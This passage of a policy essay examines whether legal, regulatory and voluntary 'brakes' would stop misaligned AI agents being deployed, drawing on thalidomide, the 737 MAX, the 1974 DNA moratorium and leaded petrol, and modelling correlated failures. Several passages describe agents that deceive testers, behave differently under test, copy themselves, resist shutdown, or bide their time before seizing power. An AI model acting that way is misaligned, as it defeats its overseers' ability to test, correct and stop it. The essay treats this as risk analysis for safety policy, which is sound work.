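EU law also prohibits agreements that restrict competition, with fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. But it exempts an agreement that brings technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves enough competition. In 1999 the European Commission used this exemption to approve a deal in which manufacturers stopped selling the least energy-efficient washing machines, partly because of the environmental benefits. Developers could cite that decision to defend a joint promise not to sell agents that fail an alignment test. The Commission would probably be sceptical, since the EU's antitrust chief thinks competition reduces AI's risks, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

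### An obstacle or an expense?

In the previous section's game, each firm makes $6 billion if both wait, and a firm that releases alone makes $5 billion. Suppose their customers pay them a total of $1 billion a month, and a court finds that an agreed three-month delay made the service worth 10% less. The customers lost $300 million, so triple damages are $900 million. If the firms put the chance of losing the case at one in three and would split the damages equally, each expects to pay $150 million. That lowers each firm's payoff from waiting together to $5.85 billion, which is still more than it would make by releasing alone. But each firm now has to be about 70% sure that the other will wait, up from 67%.

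A two-year agreed slowdown would raise the damages to $7.2 billion and each firm's expected share to $1.2 billion. If the other profits stayed the same, waiting together would earn each firm only $4.8 billion. Either firm would then earn more by releasing alone, so the agreement would collapse.

Competition law therefore comes close to blocking a long private slowdown, but it mostly just complicates a short joint pause in deploying agents whose alignment is in doubt. Companies can reduce the complications further by using a public test, an independent tester and a review letter. The law doesn't stop a company from holding back alone, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. Its rivals could adopt the same standard without an agreement if each read about it in an evaluator's published report and decided separately to follow it.

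## Restraint in other dangerous technologies

Drug companies and aircraft makers compete as hard as AI developers do, and most of what they sell is safe. People who expect the same of AI agents are assuming that societies have normally stopped unsafe products. The deployment premise is only that some misaligned systems will be deployed, so a dangerous product that the authorities withdraw after two years still counts as a case of the problem, even if the withdrawal also shows that regulation was effective.

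### Thalidomide

In September 1960 the American company William S. Merrell applied to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell thalidomide, a sedative that doctors in more than 20 other countries could already prescribe, often for morning sickness. Frances Kelsey, who had joined the FDA a month earlier, reviewed the application. UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe* recounts that she thought the claims too good to be true and found anecdotes where she expected clinical data. She rejected the application four times. In February 1961 she read a British doctor's report of nerve damage in patients, so she asked Merrell for proof that the drug did not harm a fetus. In May she reminded the company that the burden of proof lay with the applicant. Merrell complained to her boss, who backed her.

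Late in 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia linked thalidomide to babies born with missing or malformed limbs, and Merrell then withdrew its application to sell the drug in the United States. UChicago Medicine reports roughly 8,000 affected births worldwide, while *Epidemiological Surveillance of Birth Defects Compatible with Thalidomide Embryopathy in Brazil* reports about 10,000 victims. The United States had 17 cases, ten of them involving pills that Merrell had sent to 1,267 doctors for what it called an investigational trial.

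According to the FDA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey*, she refused to approve thalidomide because the evidence of its safety was inadequate, about a year before researchers found that it caused birth defects. A regulator with similar powers could refuse to approve the log-deleting model without knowing why it had deleted the logs. Kelsey's refusal is the best precedent for blocking a model because its alignment is in doubt.

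Kelsey's powers came from an earlier disaster. In 1937 a medicine made with a toxic solvent killed 107 people, and the next year Congress required companies to satisfy the FDA that new drugs were safe. But if the agency did not act within 60 days, the company could start selling. On 10 October 1962, President Kennedy signed a law that changed this. As FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* explains, companies now needed the agency's approval before selling a drug, and had to prove that it was both safe and effective. Kelsey had already put the burden of proving safety on the maker, though the 1962 law often gets the credit. For safety, the law's main change was that a company could no longer start selling a drug just because the FDA had not acted in time.

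Congress passed the law less than three months after the Washington Post published Kelsey's story, though Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959 and Congress could build on his bill. Europe was slower, despite having suffered far more. The European Economic Community required prior approval of medicines from January 1965, according to *A review of the differences and similarities between generic drugs*. Britain's new system began only in 1971 and left thousands of older drugs on sale without further review. *A historical argument for regulatory failure in the case of Primodos* traces the history of one of them.

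Kelsey's delay also worked partly because patients abroad were unknowingly testing the drug. If every country had refused thalidomide for that year, officials would have had to find the danger in trials, and few trials of the time looked for harm to a fetus. A worldwide delay in releasing an AI agent would likewise help little without good tests.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX on 8 March 2017. A Lion Air MAX crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing another 157. In both crashes, new flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor.

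After the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, the FAA told airlines how pilots should respond to the fault but let the planes keep flying. Its analysts estimated in December 2018 that without a fix the design might cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency was relying on Boeing to finish new software before another crash happened.

China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 11 March 2019, the day after the second crash, and Indonesia followed nine hours later. Singapore, Australia, Britain, India and the European Union acted on 12 March. That day the acting head of the FAA still saw no basis for a grounding. Canada barred the plane on 13 March. The United States, the last major holdout according to the Los Angeles Times' *FAA orders 737 Max planes grounded* (2019), did the same hours later. The FAA cited new evidence from the wreckage that the two crashes were similar, according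 to The Regulatory Review's *The Grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2019). The FAA knew the plane better than any other regulator but acted last. South China Morning Post's *China taking lead to ground Boeing 737 MAX 8 signals challenge* noted the FAA's reluctance to get tough with a major American manufacturer.

By 18 March all 387 planes were out of service. The American grounding lasted 20 months and cost Boeing about $20 billion directly and an estimated $60 billion indirectly. When Boeing settled a criminal fraud charge in 2021, the penalty itself was $243.6 million, a little over 1% of the grounding's direct cost.

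Aviation has one of the strictest licensing systems in any industry, but it still let an unsafe plane enter service. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, blamed "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA", which had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. Boeing and the FAA suggested that the plane had complied with the rules. The staff replied that the rules were at fault if a compliant plane could crash twice in five months.

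### The pause in genetic engineering

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another. Some worried that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people, though nobody had been hurt. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off experiments that gave bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and experiments that used DNA from animal viruses. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

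About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and replaced the moratorium with graded precautions. The riskier an experiment seemed, the more secure the laboratory had to be, and for some work researchers had to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. Those at the meeting agreed to postpone the most dangerous experiments. These rules became the basis of official American guidelines in July 1976, and other countries adopted similar ones.

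Abiri treats this as proof that strict controls need not hold back progress, and cites Berg's statement in 2008 that 33 years of experiments had produced no public health hazard. That record is weaker evidence for the controls than it seems, because the danger may have been small from the start. Many biologists soon came to think so, and officials relaxed the guidelines within a few years. Still, the pause held while the size of the danger was unknown.

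The 1974 moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments held among a small group of scientists who knew one another, needed the same public grants, and had nothing yet to sell. The American guidelines that followed applied only to federally funded work, and Congress considered extending them to companies but never did. About a hundred times as many AI employees signed the July 2026 statement as scientists signed Paul Berg's letter calling for the moratorium, but the employees asked for less than Berg's group, which had asked colleagues to stop the experiments.

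### Leaded petrol

Leaded petrol, which stopped engines from knocking, went on sale in the United States in 1923. Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. In October 1924 five workers died after making the lead additive at a New Jersey refinery. Several local governments banned leaded petrol, and in 1925 the manufacturer suspended sales. A committee appointed by the US Surgeon General then found no good grounds for prohibition, though it asked for more research, and sales resumed in 1926.

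For about forty years, scientists paid by the industry did most of the research on the health effects of leaded petrol. The best known, Robert Kehoe, had promised that the companies would stop selling it if anyone proved it was a danger to the public. This left critics to prove the danger, with little money to do so. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that Americans carried about a hundred times the natural amount of lead in their bodies. Officials began cutting the lead in petrol in the 1970s, partly because it ruined the catalytic converters that new cars needed to meet pollution limits. The full American ban for road vehicles took effect in 1996, and in 2021 Algeria became the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars.

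Investigators can trace a plane crash to a faulty part, but leaded petrol harmed almost everybody slowly, and no parent could show that a particular tank of it had lowered a child's intelligence. Harm from an AI agent that gradually gained influence while doing useful work would be closer to the harm from leaded petrol than to the 737 MAX crashes, because it would be hard to trace to its cause.

| Case | What triggered restraint | Who decided | Delay after the first warning | Had the public already been hurt? | Other countries |
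|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide in the US | Poor evidence of safety | An FDA reviewer | None | Not by sales in the US | Withdrew it in 1961–62, after thousands of births |
| 737 MAX in the US | A second crash | The FAA and the president | 135 days after the first crash | Yes, 346 deaths | Most acted first |
| Genetic engineering | A possible danger | Scientists, then officials | About a year | No | Largely followed |
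| Leaded petrol in the US | Evidence of harm, and damage to converters | Federal officials | About 71 years to a full ban | Yes | Stopped at very different times, the last in 2021 |

In the two cases where restraint came before the harm, the product was not yet on the market. In the other two, people were already flying the plane or burning the petrol, so stopping meant grounding fleets or redesigning cars, and officials waited for proof. Four famous cases cannot establish a rule, but they suggest that restraint on AI agents would work best before release. OpenAI, for example, cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra but kept GPT-6 Astra on sale.

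### Technologies that people declined to pursue

The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, run by the research group AI Impacts, collects more cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm that would mainly fall on others. It has studied three in depth. The group's *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws the lessons from research by Jeffrey Heninger.

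Geoengineering, such as spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet, might bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth as much. Opposition from climate scientists and activists has blocked even small experiments. Many countries have restricted nuclear power, and according to AI Impacts, safety rules have made American plants ten times as expensive to build. Human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, might have brought Covid vaccines forward by more than a month, but the first such Covid trial began only after regulators had approved several vaccines.

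Social norms produced much of the restraint in all three cases, especially when regulation backed them. A company that infected volunteers without permission would have risked its standing in medicine as well as a fine. Regulators also have a personal reason to be cautious, since they take the blame for approving something harmful and get little credit for approving something good. Officials who license AI might become cautious for the same reason.

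Societies don't necessarily restrain technologies in proportion to their danger. AI Impacts considers American nuclear regulation badly mistaken, and avoiding nuclear power leads to thousands of deaths a year in some countries. Yet drivers burned leaded petrol for decades. Aschenbrenner's view that societies are too cautious fits the nuclear case well, but not that of leaded petrol.

The three cases may also have been less tempting than the totals suggest, because those who acted could not have captured all the value. Cooling the planet could benefit everyone without making money for whoever did it, and a vaccine maker could not have collected the full value of the lives saved by launching earlier. AI Impacts calls this the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance to temptation. It expects the value of AI to be easier for developers to capture than that of nuclear power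 or geoengineering.

AI Impacts' method of choosing cases also cannot show how often restraint happens. Its researchers brainstormed, asked around and picked promising examples, which is a sensible way to learn how restraint happens. To estimate how often it happens, they would also need a list of tempting, dangerous technologies that people went ahead with. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists further candidates that the group has not investigated, from airships to the genetic engineering of humans.

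In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas points out a bias in the other direction. People underestimate how common restraint has been because weapons that were never built get little attention. He notes that governments abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they undertook or considered. He has also compiled about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, many of which need further study. Motives are hard to establish, however. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars in the United States partly to a belief that petrol cars were more masculine, but poor batteries would also explain it. Cases in which people dropped a technology because it didn't work are no evidence that they would give up a useful one.

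Maas warns against being very optimistic about restraint in AI. Governments found it easier to give up projects that would take many years, earn nothing along the way and belong to a single institution. AI agents, by contrast, already earn money, and several companies build them.

### Why AI might go the same way

Only a few companies train frontier models, so officials could get to know each of them, as aviation regulators know the few makers of large airliners. Training also takes data centres that are hard to hide. AI Impacts expects the lessons of nuclear power to apply better to AI if that remains true. It adds that a data centre training an AI may look much like one updating a search engine.

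*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) argues for regulating AI by pointing to aviation, where regulation helped improve safety more than a thousandfold. Accidents drove much of that improvement because nobody could ignore them. An airline can't hide a crash, but AI developers kept some of the 2026 break-ins quiet for months.

A catastrophe would endanger AI executives too. Carlsmith observes that everyone involved in making a doomsday virus has a strong reason to keep it contained, whereas carbon emissions do little immediate harm to the emitter. But he adds that any single release may barely raise the overall risk, and that people have often risked death for power, glory or a cause. The danger also deters only people who believe in it. After the second 737 MAX crash, Boeing's chief executive assured the president that the plane was safe, and people who sincerely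 believe that will be willing to fly on it themselves.

Even if AI regulation became as good as aviation's, misaligned agents could still be deployed, since aviation regulators approved the Boeing 737 MAX. Such regulation would make these deployments rarer and end them sooner. Whether that is enough depends on how much harm an agent could do before anyone stopped it.

### Where the comparison breaks down

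Carlsmith points out that a capable AI agent with bad objectives might try to look safer than it is, which planes, rockets and nuclear plants never do. He thinks computer security is the closest comparison among familiar fields, because defenders there expect an opponent to adapt.

From 2009 Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised an official emissions test and ran the engine more cleanly during it. The deception lasted about six years and covered some 11 million cars. Researchers began to uncover it by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. So regulators can catch a product that behaves differently under test, if somebody observes it in real use. But the cars' software followed fixed rules that engineers had written, and it could not detect the researchers' equipment and change its behaviour, as an AI agent might.

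AI regulators would also have trouble deciding what to test. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) treats medicine and aviation as useful models but notes that AI changes quickly, and that people disagree more about what to measure in AI than about the outcome of a drug trial. A drug stays the same molecule after approval, whereas a developer may update an agent within weeks. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) adds that, unlike aviation software, AI may be dangerous while still in development, before a product regulator would normally see it.

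An AI agent's errors may also spread. The damage from a plane crash does not, and regulators grounded every 737 MAX in the world within eight days of the second accident. Carlsmith thinks an engineered virus is a better comparison for an agent that can copy itself and resist being stopped. Storing a virus that could kill nearly everyone would require far higher safety standards than aviation has reached after generations of accidents, and he thinks the building should be able to withstand a nuclear attack. He finds the safety record of real high-security laboratories far from reassuring. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that once catastrophically dangerous models existed, governments would have to monitor even small clusters of chips capable of running them, and that never training such models would cost far less.

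A country that builds half as many nuclear plants roughly halves the risk, but a single sufficiently powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. AI Impacts concludes that, in that case, restraint as successful as that applied to nuclear power would still be inadequate.

Planes and medicines became safe through trial and error. The US drug law of 1938 followed 107 deaths, the 1962 law came after thousands of babies were born with defects, and Boeing fixed the 737 MAX after crashes that killed 346 people. Societies could bear those losses and learn from them, but regulators could not learn from an AI error that permanently disempowered humanity.

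Most AI errors will be much smaller than that, and developers can learn from them as aircraft makers do. OpenAI, for instance, isolated its systems better after the July break-in. But lessons from a weaker agent may not apply to a stronger one. When Boeing's engineers corrected the MAX's software, they could rely on the plane to respond the same way on a test flight as with passengers on board, whereas an AI agent may behave differently when it is being tested.

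## How several imperfect brakes combine

In late 2026, a developer whose agent's alignment is in doubt could face several brakes at once. Its own framework might require it to hold the agent back, the European Commission might object, its lawyers might worry about lawsuits, and its rivals might want everyone to wait. None of these brakes is reliable alone, and their combined reliability depends mostly on whether they fail for the same reasons. Nobody has measured how often any of them fails, so the percentages below, including those from published models with assumed inputs, only illustrate the arithmetic.

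### Brakes with the same blind spot

Suppose three brakes each stop 60% of the misaligned agents that developers would otherwise release. If the brakes work independently, each lets through 40% of the agents that reach it, so 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%, get past all three. Engineers call this approach defence in depth, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) suggests it for general-purpose AI, with overlapping and independent layers.

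Now suppose all three brakes rely on the same alignment tests, which miss 30% of misaligned agents. An agent the tests miss looks sound to the company's safety staff, the regulator and the insurer, so nobody stops it. The brakes can act only on the other 70%, and 6.4% of those still get through. In total, about 34.5% of misaligned agents get through (30% + 70% × 6.4%), more than five times the earlier 6.4%.

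Part of the increase is because each brake is now weaker. It stops 60% of the 70% of misaligned agents that the tests catch, which is 42% of all misaligned agents. But making the brakes stricter hardly helps. If each one stopped six out of every seven agents that the tests caught, it would again stop 60% of all misaligned agents, yet about 30.2% would still get past all three.

| Number of brakes | Get through if brakes are independent | Get through if shared tests miss 30% | Get through if shared tests miss 15% |
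|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 58% | 49% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 34.5% | 20.4% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 30.7% | 15.9% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 30.0% | 15.0% |

Three brakes that use the better tests stop more misaligned agents than ten that use the worse ones. A legislature would therefore gain more by funding better tests than by creating another office to read the same results.

A brake with its own source of evidence also helps a great deal. If one of the three brakes stopped 60% of misaligned agents whether or not the tests had caught them, the share getting through would fall from 34.5% to about 16.5%. The evidence might come from employees who report what they have seen, records of how earlier versions behaved with customers, or research on a model's inner workings. A compulsory waiting period doesn't depend on tests either, but it delays aligned agents just as long and achieves little unless somebody learns something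 in the meantime.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines how far technical alignment methods share weaknesses. Ten methods that each fail 10% of the time would all fail at once one time in ten billion if their failures were independent, but 10% of the time if they always failed together. The paper compares seven methods with seven conditions that might defeat them. The three methods that burden developers least are training on human feedback, training on AI feedback, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. These share almost all their weaknesses, and a model that learned early to deceive could defeat all three. The analysis is exploratory and leaves out safety tests and government rules. But a model that deceived its way through training would probably try to deceive its testers too, and the legal brakes could then fail for the same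 reason as the technical methods.

The problem is familiar in other fields. Sakharov (2026), in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, discusses protection systems at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, and warns that even a small shared cause can dominate the risk of joint failure. If three devices each fail independently 1% of the time, all three fail together once in a million times. A shared fault that disables all three once in a thousand times makes joint failure about a thousand times as likely. In 2008 an electrical fault at the collider released helium into the tunnel much faster than the worst case in an earlier risk analysis. An underestimate like that weakens every precaution based on it.

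Brakes can fail together for political as well as technical reasons. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) notes that safety researchers have moved beyond older models of layered defence that treat failures as random. If a Chinese company released a surprisingly good agent, Congress might relax the law, regulators might hesitate to enforce it, and American companies might use the clauses that let them loosen their own rules when a rival goes ahead. Several brakes could then fail within weeks, even if the tests were excellent.

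### Many decisions

Brakes have to work every time a developer wants to release a misaligned agent, and Carlsmith warns that small risks accumulate over time and across developers. Suppose five developers each make four release decisions, and each decision has a 5% chance of putting a misaligned agent into use. If the decisions are independent, the chance of at least one bad release is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Reducing the risk per decision to 1% lowers that chance to about 18%, and reducing it to 0.5% lowers it to about 10%.

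If 15% of the agents that developers want to release are misaligned, brakes that rely on shared tests and let 34.5% of the misaligned agents through leave a risk of about 5% per decision. Independent brakes that let 6.4% through leave a risk of about 1%. The shared tests could account for the entire difference.

Twenty decisions is a small number, given that OpenAI alone released at least five models between September and November 2026. Over 100 independent decisions, the risk per decision would have to be no more than about 0.1% to keep the chance of any bad release below 10%.

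Real decisions are correlated, because developers use similar methods and alignment may turn out to be easy or hard for all of them. In the extreme case, where all 20 decisions go well or badly together, the chance of at least one bad release is only 5%. In a milder case, suppose there is a 75% chance that alignment is easy, with a 1% risk per decision, and a 25% chance that it is hard, with a 17% risk. The average risk is still 5%, but the chance of at least one bad release is about 38%, compared with 64% if the decisions were independent.

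Correlation between developers therefore makes at least one bad release less likely, whereas correlation between the brakes on a single agent makes it more likely. But the expected number of bad releases is one in all of these examples, so correlation between developers only bunches them together. If alignment proved hard, the developers would release three or four misaligned agents on average. Those agents might also fail in similar ways at about the same time, which would be hardest for the authorities to handle.

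### When only careful developers stop

As more developers become able to build powerful agents, Carlsmith expects them to differ more in their beliefs, their tolerance for risk and the rules they face. The hypothetical firm from the first section releases its agent if it puts the chance of a harmful failure below 25%. Suppose the true chance is 30%, and five such firms each have an independent one-in-five chance of estimating it at below 25%. The chance that at least one firm releases its agent is then 67%, even though a typical firm would wait.

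He compares this to the winner's curse, in which the winning bidder in an auction is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. Similarly, the developer that releases an agent whose alignment is in doubt is likely to be one that underestimated the danger.

The problem may get worse over time. A developer that neglects alignment can devote more researchers and chips to making its models more capable, so it may improve them faster. If careful developers slow down and careless ones do not, the least careful developers may end up with the most capable systems. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that those willing to abandon safety may reach superintelligence first. Having more developers may also increase haste, since *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a model in which dividing an industry among more firms shifts its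 resources towards speed.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people playing a simplified race were more likely to choose the unsafe option when they were behind. If companies behave the same way, a developer that overtakes a cautious leader may have cut corners to do it. But companies have regulators, customers and reputations to consider, so the experiment is only suggestive. Carlsmith also notes that responsible developers may attract more money and talent, which would help them stay ahead.

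A leader can also stop for a while without losing its lead. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay Carlsmith wrote after joining Anthropic, calls this "burning a lead" and distinguishes it from dropping out of the race. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a rival with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and a rival with a hundredth in about four and a half.

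Rivals with more computing power would catch up sooner with a leader that stops. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that starts six months behind and takes 12 months to catch up. The follower initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's ideas and has less to copy as the gap closes. With as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months.

The timing of a slowdown matters as well as its length. In Gan's model, a cap on monthly risk makes the leading country less likely to cause a catastrophe but raises the risk for the world as a whole. The cap slows the leader most when its systems are already very capable, which gives a less careful follower a chance to catch up at the most dangerous stage.

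### What a delay has to achieve

A brake that only postpones a release helps if researchers use the time to align the agent better, or to improve the tests enough to detect its misalignment. More precisely, waiting reduces the total risk if it lowers the risk from the release by more than the risk that builds up in the meantime.

*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* puts rough numbers on this condition. During each year of waiting, about 0.75% of the population dies from causes that a safe superintelligence might prevent, and civilisation faces perhaps a 0.1% risk of some other catastrophe. Carlsmith concludes that waiting is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misalignment by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year, depending on how one counts those harms. He thinks researchers could easily manage that for at least a few years. If someone will eventually release the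 agent anyway, the case for waiting depends on how fast the risk falls, so a 5% risk that falls by two points a year justifies waiting but a 50% risk that never falls does not.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) separates the risk of moving to a stronger model from the risk of using existing ones, which builds up every month. Stopping new releases removes only the first risk, so some of the danger continues during a pause.

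In the main scenario of that paper, development at full speed carries a 75% risk of catastrophe, and a 12-month pause cuts it to 40%. Gan took both figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the drop does not show that pauses work. Gan then calculated that each month of safety research would have to remove 8.3% of all later danger to produce that drop. By the same formula, research half as productive would leave a risk of about 57% after the pause. If the research achieved nothing, the pause would slightly increase the risk, to about 76%.

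Even at the assumed rate, the 50 days between the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra and the release of GPT-6.2 Astra would have removed only about 13% of later danger. The true rate could be much lower for a fault such as deception.

How long a developer can wait depends on its rivals. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms whose profits would end if a disaster occurred. In the cautious outcome, the leading firm stops when its systems get too far ahead of safety research, and waits until either the research or its rival catches up. The pause makes the next step safer if the research catches up first. If the rival does, the pause may only postpone the danger, unless a stronger law takes effect in the meantime.

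### Three things the brakes might achieve

The claim that the brakes will work could mean that developers will never deploy a misaligned agent, that they will deploy only a few, or that none of those they deploy will cause large-scale harm. The table uses the earlier example of 20 independent decisions with a 5% risk each, and assumes that one in ten misaligned agents causes large-scale harm once in use.

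| Claim | Chance that it holds | What it affects in Carlsmith's argument |
|---|---|---|
| Developers deploy no misaligned agents | 36% | Contradicts the deployment premise, and so undermines premise 4 |
| They deploy no more than two | 92% | Leaves the deployment premise standing, but makes premise 4 less likely |
| None causes large-scale harm | 90% | Leaves the deployment premise standing, but weakens premise 4 or premise 5 |

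If one developer deploys a misaligned agent even once, the claim that nobody deploys one is false. Brakes on release could not make the claim true on their own, because an agent might escape during testing.

Keeping the number of misaligned agents small matters for the fourth premise because Carlsmith's threshold of $1 trillion, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, applies to the combined damage from all such systems, and fewer of them should do less damage in total. But the number matters less if a single agent could do that much harm alone, or if many copies of the same agent are in use.

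Whether any of these agents causes large-scale harm depends heavily on what people do after deployment. If they keep the total damage below $1 trillion, the fourth premise is false. If the damage is greater but people regain control, the fourth premise is true but the fifth, that humanity permanently loses power, is false. Recalls, emergency shutdowns and incident reports can therefore weaken the argument even though they come too late to prevent a deployment.

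Carlsmith calls people's responses to AI failures "correction". A laboratory that notices an agent trying to open a Bitcoin wallet can shut it down, but an agent that has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers would be very hard to remove. He expects serious failures to prompt recalls, new laws and perhaps international agreements, and thinks these could well be enough to avert a catastrophe. But an agent with long-term goals might behave well for years after deployment, until it had a good chance of gaining power without anyone stopping it. A long period without serious harm would therefore be only weak evidence that the brakes had worked.
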